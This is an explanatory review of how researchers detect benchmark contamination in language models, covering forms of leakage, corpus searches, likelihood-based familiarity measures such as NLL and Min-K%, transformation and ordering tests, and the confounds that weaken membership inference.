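# Combining likelihood signals and transformation tests as evidence of data leakage in language models

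## What leakage is and what would count as evidence of it

Data leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a language model's training data. Developers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known correct answers. A model trained on those questions may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers outside the company that built a model can seldom inspect its training data, so they try to infer leakage from the model's behaviour.

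An item from OpenbookQA, a benchmark of elementary science questions, shows how leakage happens. The question is which animal a red-tailed hawk searching for prey would most likely swoop down on, and the options are an eagle, a cow, a gecko and a deer. The answer is the gecko. Researchers working on the benchmark printed the item in a paper to illustrate their method, with its answer and the supporting fact that hawks eat lizards. The paper went onto a public preprint server, and from there its text entered the Pile, a 1.3-terabyte collection that developers use to train language models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, found the item there with a search engine they built for 46 terabytes of internet text.

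Leaked text can affect a model's answers because of how the model is trained. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of general text and adjusts its parameters so that the tokens that did come next receive higher probability. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected sets of examples, such as questions with worked answers, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Pre-training on the Pile therefore raises the probability of "gecko" after the sentence about the hawk. When an evaluator later asks the model the question, it may answer "gecko" for that reason alone or because many other pages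 describe hawks catching small animals, and the evaluator records the same correct answer in both cases.

### Three claims that people run together

Saying that a model "has seen the test" can mean that the text was in its training data (membership), that the model has stored the text well enough to reproduce it or be helped by it (memorisation), or that part of its score comes from leakage and would vanish on equivalent unseen items (score inflation). Membership does not guarantee memorisation, and memorisation does not guarantee score inflation. If the hawk sentence appeared once, early in a long training run, training on later text may have erased every trace of it. If the model can complete the sentence word for word but would have picked the gecko anyway, memorisation has not raised its score.

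Both gaps appear in experiments where the researchers controlled the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained certain inserted texts, including benchmark items, repeated up to 256 times. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) showed benchmark questions four times to a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, done on ordinary data, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In a much smaller model, even 144 repetitions left no advantage if enough clean text followed.

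A model is less likely to forget items leaked late in training. In the Hubble experiments, items inserted in the last quarter of training left a stronger trace than items spread over the whole run. Post-training comes later still, so the same may apply to items leaked at that stage.

Magar and Schwartz (2022) had already found a gap between memorisation and inflated scores in *Data Contamination*. They inserted labelled test examples into the pre-training text of BERT, an early and small language model. They then compared seen with unseen examples on two measures: how well the model could fill in a missing label, and how accurate it was at the task after fine-tuning (further training on that task). In one configuration, the advantage for seen examples was 15% on the labels and under 1% on the task. Wei and colleagues found a case where memorisation lowered accuracy. They inserted items from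 WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, in multiple-choice form and then tested the model on the same items as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model was less accurate on these than on items it had never seen, and its accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose.

The effect of leakage on a score also depends on how hard the leaked items are. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as part true performance and part contamination, and simulates ways of separating the two. Leaving the score uncorrected worked comparatively well when the leaked items were easy, because leakage does not change the result on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway. When the leaked items were hard, leakage turned wrong answers into right ones.

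Leakage can also raise scores on items that never leaked. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, on copies of half the items in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the copied half and the other half. It barely changed on a related benchmark, but the model scored near chance there, so that comparison is weak. The gain on MuSR is not score inflation in the sense used here, because it extends to unseen items of the same kind. It still misleads anyone who reads the score as a measure of general reasoning, and testing on new questions of the same kind would not expose the problem. It is unclear how common the effect is. The Hubble models, which met their test items during pre-training, showed little or none of it.

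Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A rights holder may care only about whether a text was in the training data. For someone reading a leaderboard, leakage that doesn't change scores is nearly irrelevant. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) takes this position, but adds that the amount of leakage and its effect are worth studying separately.

### The forms that leakage takes

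The plainest form of leakage is a test item that appears verbatim in the training data. Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of those stretches occurred in a corpus. By that measure, 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, was dirty in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training corpus. Across all the benchmarks they checked against that corpus, 82.6% of dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own wording, and 10.9% appeared with no answer.

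A whole benchmark can enter the training data at once. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) found in *LessLeak-Bench* that the training data of the code model StarCoder contained all of QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs, each with a bug to repair. Someone had copied the benchmark into a public GitHub repository that became part of the corpus. Post-training data can also contain benchmark items. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in a post-training dataset for Olmo 3. The model's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

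Paraphrased leakage is harder to detect. The same researchers searched Olmo 3's data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different algorithm. Every MBPP item had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. These duplicates do not always help a model solve the test item. When Wei and colleagues pre-trained a model on paraphrased MMLU questions, it failed to answer the originals.

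A test item can also leak in translation, in which case the leaked text and the item may share no words. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted models on translated test sets. The models' scores on the original benchmarks rose, and the detection methods then in use missed the contamination.

Training data can contain the answer to a test question without the question itself. Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder's training data included six of the software projects that supplied the bugs in BugsInPy, a program-repair benchmark. Later versions of such a project contain the corrected code, but nothing marks it as the solution to a test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the general point that deleting the exact questions can leave behind solution fragments, synthetic examples and text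 generated by other models, which may still point towards the right answer.

The last form of leakage is discussion of the item, as in the hawk example. Xu and colleagues also traced a case to a blog post that quoted a sample question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, without giving the answer. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that these forms raise scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees, so saying only that a benchmark "leaked" conveys little.

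### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training corpus can get direct evidence of membership by searching it for each test item. A match shows where the text came from and whether the answer appeared with it. Developers routinely run such searches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan of the training data for any run of eight words or word pieces shared with any of 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents.

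A figure that low offers only limited reassurance, because it counts documents rather than test items. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that semantic duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 training items, yet these covered all of MBPP. They also tried standard filters that match on shared strings, including reconstructions of those that leading developers have published, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that finds more matches by tolerating small differences in wording, and lists 36 benchmark items that only the tolerant search flagged.

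Looser matching also produces false alarms, so people have to check the matches. Zhou and colleagues made 1.7 trillion automatic comparisons between StarCoder's training files and 83 software benchmarks. Human annotators reviewed more than 6,600 flagged pairs and judged only about 28% to be true duplicates.

For most models, nobody outside the developer can attempt any of this. Many developers do not disclose their pre-training data, including several who publish the finished model. Anyone can download Llama 3 or DeepSeek-Coder, for example, but not the text they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues chose StarCoder largely because its data were public.

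Finding an item in the training corpus shows only that it was there. As Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, it cannot by itself prove that the item affected an answer. One way to look for an effect is to compare scores on leaked and unleaked items. On the programming benchmark APPS, one version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at the first attempt, against 0.9% of the rest. Leakage probably explains some of that gap, but problems that people copy and discuss widely may also be easier. In the Olmo 3 data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. A gap between two different sets of problems therefore cannot separate the effect of leakage from the effect of difficulty.

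### What an outsider can observe

Without the corpus, the available evidence depends on how much of the model the developer exposes.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (the model's parameters) | Compute the probability of every token in any text, read the model's internal activations, train the model further | Memorisation, and membership by inference |
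| Token probabilities only | Compute how predictable a test item is to the model, if the interface returns probabilities for text that the user supplies | The same, with fewer ways to check |
| Answers only | Score the model on original and altered items, sample repeated answers, ask it to complete a test item from memory | Score inflation, and sometimes memorisation |

Researchers can examine a model most fully when its weights are open, but they have not yet found a decisive test for leakage. Braun trained simple classifiers on internal activations to tell suspect items from comparable clean ones, but found no reliable sign of leakage after correcting for differences in the texts, even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

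Even a model's answers alone can occasionally be evidence of leakage. A model that has memorised an item puts very high probability on one continuation, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a method that looks for this peak in the model's outputs. A model that is sure of an easy answer could produce a similar peak. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and access used, and never as proof that the training data were clean.

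### Two indirect signals

Most of what follows concerns two kinds of measurement. A familiarity signal measures how predictable a text is to a model. The most common is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative log probability the model assigns to the text's tokens, which can only be computed with access to token probabilities. A transformation test needs only the model's answers. It compares the model's score on the original items with its score on altered versions, and the difference is called the performance drop.

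Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried a transformation test on models whose exposure to the test set was known. When paraphrases replaced the original questions, models fine-tuned on the test set lost 18.7 percentage points more than their clean base models. Models fine-tuned only on the benchmark's legitimate training examples lost no more than the base models. But the transformation test missed every model trained on the paraphrases themselves, even though those models had also seen the content of the test questions.

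NLL measures how predictable a text is to a model, not whether familiarity with the text affected the model's answers. If performance drops when questions are reworded, the cause is still unknown. Both signals can also occur without leakage. A model may find a stock phrase predictable without having seen that particular item, and a rewritten question may just be harder. Because a stock phrase does not make the rewritten question harder, coincidence is a less plausible explanation when an item shows both signals than when it shows only one. How much less plausible depends on whether the two kinds of error arise independently and whether the two signals identify the same items in practice.

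## How likelihood is used to measure a model's familiarity with a text

An evaluator measures a model's familiarity with a text by running the model over it, without generating anything new, and recording the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The evaluator must then turn these probabilities into a score that reflects the model's exposure to the text and not merely how easy the text is to predict.

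### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the basic score is

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. Because each is below 1, the product of thousands of them is too small for a computer to handle reliably. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* (2026) explains that logarithms avoid this problem by turning the product into a sum. The minus sign makes the result positive, so a higher NLL means a more surprising text.

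Perplexity is exp(NLL), so it carries the same information on a different scale. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

The table gives invented probabilities for two sentences of five tokens each.

| Sentence | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.14 |
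| Unfamiliar | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 4.41 |

For the memorised sentence, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.11, which add up to 0.65 and average 0.13. For the unfamiliar sentence, they are 0.92, 1.39, 0.51, 3.91 and 0.69, which add up to 7.42. More than half of that total comes from the fourth token, to which the model assigned a probability of only 2%.

The evaluator also has to choose which part of a test item to score. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) joined each question to its answer but computed perplexity on the answer alone, because a developer may have trained the model to predict only the answers.

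### Why raw scores from different models are not comparable

Dividing a text's total negative log-likelihood by its number of tokens keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they are long. But models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign a 30-character sentence a total negative log-likelihood of 6.0, and one splits it into five tokens while the other splits it into eight. Their averages per token are 1.2 and 0.75, although both gave the sentence the same probability. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models a score of 0.2.

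Even when normalised by character, NLL depends on a model's general ability. Larger models and those with more training predict most text better, including text they have never seen. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) estimated from nine models that average NLL on code fell by 0.014 for each additional trillion training tokens and by 0.002 for each additional billion parameters. An NLL of 0.5 may therefore be unusually low for one model and ordinary for another. Ramos and colleagues compared raw values only between models in the same family.

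Percentile ranks allow a limited comparison between model families. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ranked the test items by NLL separately for each model. An item at the tenth percentile is among the most predictable tenth for that model, whatever its raw NLL. Ranks don't show the overall level of NLL, because every model has a most predictable tenth, whether it has never seen the benchmark or has memorised all of it.

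### Correcting for text that is easy to predict

Some texts have a low NLL for any competent model. One remedy is to compare the score with an estimate of how predictable the text is in itself. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of this idea in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*.

The correction that needs the least computation uses zlib, a general-purpose compression program. Zlib replaces repeated strings with pointers to their earlier occurrences, so repetitive text compresses well. The evaluator divides the text's total negative log-likelihood under the model by its compressed size. If two texts each have a total negative log-likelihood of 200 and compress to 100 and 400 bytes, their ratios are 2.0 and 0.5. The second is more suspicious because repetition cannot explain why the model predicted it so well. The correction accounts only for repetition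 within the text, so it does not adjust for a stock phrase that occurs once there but is common elsewhere.

Another comparison sets the model's likelihood for a text against that of a smaller model trained on the same data. A text that both models predict well is probably easy, but the larger model may have memorised a text that only it predicts well. Shi and colleagues, for example, paired the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the 7-billion-parameter version. Few evaluators have a suitable pair, and the comparison can miss memorisation if the smaller model has memorised the text too.

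For a fine-tuned model, the natural reference is the same model before fine-tuning. JetBrains describes a method that makes this comparison only at tokens the fine-tuned model failed to rank first. Where the model predicts correctly, both versions may give the token a high probability, so comparing them provides little information. At the errors, the method compares the total increase in the correct tokens' probabilities after fine-tuning with the total decrease. Mostly upward shifts suggest that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

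Neighbourhood comparison needs no second model. The evaluator makes several slightly altered copies of the text, called neighbours, usually by swapping a few words, and compares their average NLL with that of the original. The model's predictions depended heavily on the exact wording if the original scores 0.13 and its neighbours average 1.1, but not if the scores are 1.48 and 1.6. The neighbours share the original's subject and style, so the comparison corrects for both. The method requires running the model on every copy, and clumsy substitutions can raise the copies' NLL even when the model has never seen the original.

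### Min-K% and Min-K%++

An average can hide the tokens that matter most. Suppose a model gives every token of one text a probability of about 0.415, and gives the five tokens of another 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.90. Both texts have an average NLL of 0.88, but the second contains a token that the model gave a probability of only 0.02.

Shi and colleagues proposed that such outliers are typical of unseen text, because training on a text raises the probability of even its unusual words. Their measure, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. They chose k = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50 on a validation set. In a five-token text, 20% is one token, so the first text scores −0.88 and the second −3.91. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data.

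Min-K% still treats a low probability the same way whatever the alternatives were. A rare name may have a probability of 0.2 because many names were possible, and still be the model's best guess. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, argue that training tends to make the observed token a peak, more probable than the rival tokens. They therefore rescale each token's log-probability before averaging the lowest k%:

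z = (log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of the next token over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probability for each token, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation.

Their illustration uses a ten-token vocabulary and a target token with probability 0.2 in two different settings. If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the target is the model's top choice and z is 2.0. If one other token has 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, z is about −0.5. Min-K% would give the target the same score in both settings.

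Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, replace μ with the log-probability of the model's top choice, so the score penalises confident wrong guesses most heavily. They also average scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, since memorised text usually spans consecutive tokens.

These refinements need more access to the model and do not always improve detection. Min-K%++ requires the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which closed models generally do not provide, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes. The same paper observes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, and its own method calibrates token probabilities against the tokens' frequency in a reference collection. Min-K%++ clearly beat plain loss in Kwak and Kim's tests, but in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*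 (2026) it did slightly worse than plain perplexity on the shortest texts.

### Completing the text

N-gram accuracy measures whether the model can continue a text word for word. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Xu, Wang and colleagues chose five starting points spread across each test item, gave the model all the text before each point, and had it generate the next five tokens, always choosing the most probable one. A completion counted as correct only if all five tokens matched the original. They found that Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, completed every 5-gram correctly in 25 problems from the test set of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

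The measure needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models. It is stricter than NLL, since a model can give the right token a high probability and still rank another one first. It can also reject a match over a trivial difference. Ramos and colleagues report a case in which Llama 3.1 70B inserted a line break inside a function definition, and an otherwise correct 5-gram counted as a miss. Looser matching, based on the number of edits between the output and the original text, avoids this.

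High accuracy may also result from predictable text, so Xu, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrased versions of each benchmark for comparison. One model's 5-gram accuracy on one benchmark's training set fell from 38.47% on the originals to 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative fall of 44%. ChatGPT's phrasing could account for part of such a fall, so the researchers subtracted the relative fall on the benchmark's test set from the relative fall on its training set. A large positive difference suggests that the model trained on the training set. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have seen both sets or neither.

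### Changing the order

A paraphrase alters the words, which may make them harder to predict. Changing only the order of interchangeable parts avoids much of that problem.

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests for leaked multiple-choice questions by computing the log-probability of each question with its options in every order. For example, a question asking which of ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage is not an example of connective tissue means the same in all 24 orders of its options. The method classifies the question as leaked if the published order scores highest. It would wrongly classify an unseen question as leaked one time in 24 if all orders were equally natural, but often they are not, as when the options are numbers in ascending order.

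To check the method, Ni and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 MMLU questions and then tested it on those and 500 others. The classification was right 71% of the time after one pass over the training questions and 91% after ten. If someone shuffled the options before training, the memorised order is unknown, so they instead look for any order whose log-probability is far above the rest. This version did no better than guessing after a single training pass.

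The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four options to more than 3.6 million for ten. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, reduced the computation by scoring only two options at a time, which leaves 90 ordered pairs for a ten-option question. They compared this shortcut with the full method and with a form of n-gram completion, using models they had trained on 300 benchmark items for ten passes. No method was best in every case, but n-gram completion did best for all four models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage.

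Hidayat and colleagues also tried flagging an item whenever either of two methods flagged it. This caught more leaked items but usually produced enough false alarms to lower overall performance. Whether adding a signal strengthens the evidence therefore depends on how the signals are combined.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, apply the idea to a whole benchmark. A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of its items. The evaluator joins all the items in their published order, computes the log-probability of the result, and repeats this for many random orders. If the model has not seen the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order is equally likely to land at any rank among the others. With 99 random orders, it would have the highest log-probability only one time in 100. The rank therefore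 gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme without contamination, which most familiarity measures lack.

The guarantee depends on the order being arbitrary. If the questions were sorted by topic, neighbouring items would help to predict each other, and the published order would score well without any leakage. A positive result applies only to the file as a whole and does not identify the memorised items. The test is also not designed to detect items that reached the training data separately.

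### Adding context from the same dataset

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), described in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025), adds text in front of each item. It is based on the observation that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better after seeing an example of it. If the model trained on the dataset, the example helps little and may disrupt the recall of memorised wording.

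To compute a CoDeC score, the evaluator first averages the log-probabilities of an item's tokens with no text before the item. The evaluator then places another item from the dataset before it and computes the average again, leaving out the item's first ten tokens so that the jump between texts does not distort the result. The score is the percentage of items in the dataset for which the second average is lower than the first, meaning that the added example made prediction worse.

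Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data, using datasets known to be in that data and others published after training ended. Given a random pair of one seen and one unseen dataset, CoDeC scored the seen one higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for plain loss and 89.6% for the zlib ratio. These results apply to whole datasets, and CoDeC does not determine whether a particular item leaked.

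A high CoDeC score does not establish membership, even for a dataset. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on fragments or altered versions of the data raised the score too. They accept this because they want to detect reliance on patterns particular to a dataset as well as exact copies. They treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, especially when their items were so varied that an example from the same set did not help the model. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, since a high score is more suspicious when one model stands out than when all of them score high.

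An older method called ReCaLL applies a similar principle to single texts. It adds a passage the model has not seen before the text, then divides the text's log-likelihood with the passage by its log-likelihood without it. A larger ratio means the passage hurt prediction more, which suggests that the model was trained on the text. *Enhancing Pre-training Data Detection in LLMs Through Discriminative and Symmetric Prefix Selection* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection performance varied by up to 30% depending on the passage.

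### Testing bug benchmarks for familiarity

Ramos and colleagues applied negative log-likelihood and 5-gram accuracy to bug benchmarks, which researchers use to test whether a model can repair programs. These benchmarks collect real faults from open-source software together with the developers' fixes, which had often been public for years before the models were trained.

The study covered five benchmarks. Defects4J, a Java collection first released in 2014, is the most widely used. The others are BugsInPy for Python, BugsC++, SWE-bench Lite, and GitBug-Java. SWE-bench Lite draws on well-known Python projects, and GitBug-Java is a 2023 benchmark whose makers chose recent bugs to reduce leakage. For comparison, the researchers gathered 3,214 Java and Python repositories from 2024, each with at least 100 GitHub stars as a rough sign of quality. They filtered out code that also appeared in older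 repositories and sampled 250 files per language.

They then tested nine open models, none of which had been instruction-tuned. For each bug, they scored the whole corrected file because that is where a memorised solution would appear. They processed long files in overlapping chunks. The table lists NLL, then 5-gram accuracy, for four of the models.

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code | BugsC++ |
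|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 / 82% | 0.58 / 55% | 0.85 / 48% | 0.48 / 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 / 64% | 0.56 / 53% | 0.90 / 50% | 0.48 / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 / 51% | 0.67 / 45% | 1.03 / 41% | 0.77 / 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 / 56% | 0.61 / 52% | 0.76 / 51% | 0.55 / 56% |

The evidence is strongest for CodeGen-Multi, the oldest model in the study. Its NLL on new Java code was more than five times its NLL on Defects4J. Given the opening lines of a function from one Defects4J solution, it reproduced the next lines exactly, including the programmers' comments. It also had a low NLL of 0.38 on SWE-bench Lite. That benchmark was published after the model was trained, but the underlying projects are older, and some of the fixes date from 2017.

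The results for the other models are less clear. In the full results from Ramos and colleagues, Defects4J had the lowest NLL for only five of the nine models, although they write that it did for every model. BugsC++ was slightly more predictable for three of the other four, and new Python code for the fourth. Code in one language may be easier to predict than code in another, so the fairest comparison is within Java, where Defects4J had the lowest NLL for all nine models.

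The new repositories are an imperfect baseline. Five of the nine models had a lower NLL on the new Python code than on BugsInPy, the opposite of what leakage would produce. The researchers acknowledge that the new code may be of a different kind from the benchmark projects, and that some of its files looked like adaptations of older ones.

A separate search found 80% of the repositories behind Defects4J, and 39% of those behind GitBug-Java, in the latest version of The Stack, a public code collection used to train many models. However, a repository may be in the collection without the corrected version of a particular file. NLL has a related weakness. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model that has memorised the faulty version of a file will also predict most of the corrected version well.

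Ramos and colleagues concluded that leakage is a serious problem for Defects4J, especially with CodeGen-Multi, and that Llama 3.1 showed limited signs of memorisation. They attributed the difference to Llama's much larger training set. They advised researchers to report results on newer benchmarks such as GitBug-Java alongside the older ones, and to consider NLL, 5-gram accuracy and membership together. They did not test whether the models repaired the more familiar bugs more often, or whether the models could still repair those bugs after the code was changed. De Koning and colleagues later extended the NLL measurements to the full Defects4J benchmark to examine the link between familiarity and repair success.

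## Why a familiar text need not have been in the training data

A model can assign a low NLL to a text it was never trained on. The text may consist of common phrases, follow a familiar template, belong to a style or period that the training data cover well, or repeat what other documents say.

### Ordinary causes of low NLL

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, checked how many of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out test documents also occur in its training portion. On average, 76.9% of the sequences in code from GitHub did, as did 62.3% of those in legal texts and 41.0% of those in biomedical papers. A program can therefore be absent from the training data even though most of its short sequences occur there.

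Templates have the same effect. The figure was 72.8% for DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises that reuse a limited set of sentence patterns with different numbers. A model trained on thousands of these exercises will also predict new ones well.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of related documents experimentally. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has published the training data and the order in which the model saw them. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training before post-training, replacing a small part of the data with 7,814 other documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. To choose these, they paired documents of similar length and difficulty and picked one from each pair at random. They compared the resulting model with the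 developer's own, which had trained on the same data without the substitutions.

A single insertion of an arXiv paper into the training data raised its log-probability by 0.0232 per token more than that of a paired paper that was left out. But the log-probability of arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted also rose, by 0.0421 per token, although the inserted documents made up only 0.135% of the tokens. Training on other papers of the same kind thus had a larger effect than training on the paper itself. An outsider who sees only the final NLL cannot separate the two effects.

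### Seen and unseen texts from different periods

Researchers check a familiarity signal by testing whether it separates texts in a model's training data from texts outside it. They often report the AUC, the probability that the signal ranks a random seen text as more familiar than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Some researchers report the share of seen texts the signal correctly flags at a threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of unseen ones, such as 5%.

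An easy way to find texts a model hasn't seen is to take ones written after its training data were collected. Shi, Ajith and colleagues did this for WikiMIA, the dataset on which they tested Min-K%. Its seen texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. The two groups therefore differ in the period they cover as well as in whether the model was trained on them.

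Duan and colleagues showed how much the period of the unseen texts can matter. They applied five likelihood measures to Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. When the unseen Wikipedia texts came from the Pile's own test portion, the best measure reached an AUC of 0.579 on the largest model. With the same model and seen texts, that measure reached 0.796 when the unseen texts were articles created from August 2023 onwards. These later articles shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 39.3% for the earlier ones. Selecting unseen texts with little overlap had a similar effect without any change of date, raising the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers from 0.512 to 0.792.

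Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then tried to separate seen from unseen texts without querying a language model. Their simplest "blind" classifier extracted the dates in a text and labelled it as seen if all of them fell before 2023. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, this rule detected 52.3% of the seen texts, while Min-K%++, the best published method on that dataset, detected 43.2%. A second classifier learned which words were typical of each group from 80% of the texts, and detected 94.7% of the seen texts in the remaining 20%.

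A third classifier looked for rare phrases that occurred almost only in seen texts. Using whichever classifier suited each dataset, the researchers matched or beat the best published result on all eight they examined.

| Dataset | Source of the unseen texts | Measure | Best method using a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages on later events | Detection at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
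| BookMIA | Books published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Later articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Later papers | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Papers from March 2023 | Detection at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Papers from March 2023 | Detection at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Machine-translated image captions | Detection at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
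| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site later | Detection at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Such differences remained even in some datasets designed to remove them. Every book in the Project Gutenberg set dates from between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed the preface it adds to each book, for instance by replacing ".htm" links with ".html" links, and the classifier detected these changes. Even on the text of the books alone, it detected 16.6% of the seen books at a 1% false-positive rate. In the arXiv set that compares adjacent months, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name linked to a conference deadline that month.

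A high score on such a dataset is not evidence that a method detects training data, because a classifier with no access to the model can score just as high. These results do not prove that Min-K%++ and similar methods respond only to dates and formatting, since most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples and those methods do not.

The same doubt applies to an audit that compares an old benchmark with newly written material, as Ramos and colleagues did with code from 2024. It also applies to Zawalski and colleagues' test of CoDeC, which used later datasets as its unseen data.

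### Drawing both groups from one shuffled corpus

Using a corpus with its own held-out portion and deleting any held-out text that closely resembles the training data is an imperfect remedy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this filtering creates a new difference in the mix of documents between the two portions. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both are in the training portion, removing duplicates there leaves one, but if both are in the held-out portion, both survive, because the filter compares held-out texts only with the training portion. They cite earlier work in which a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on data filtered in this way.

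Their own method uses the order in which a model sees its training texts. Developers usually shuffle the corpus before training, and some publish the shuffled order along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the model has seen only the texts before that point. Because the order is random, the seen and unseen texts should not differ as groups in date, topic or style.

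For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000 and took unseen texts from the next 1,500 steps. For a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, they used step 400,000 and took unseen texts from steps 401,000 to 452,000. They first confirmed that blind classifiers failed on both corpora, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. They then tested measures including plain loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL. None did reliably better than guessing on any Pythia model. The highest AUC on OLMo was 0.521, with a standard error of 0.013.

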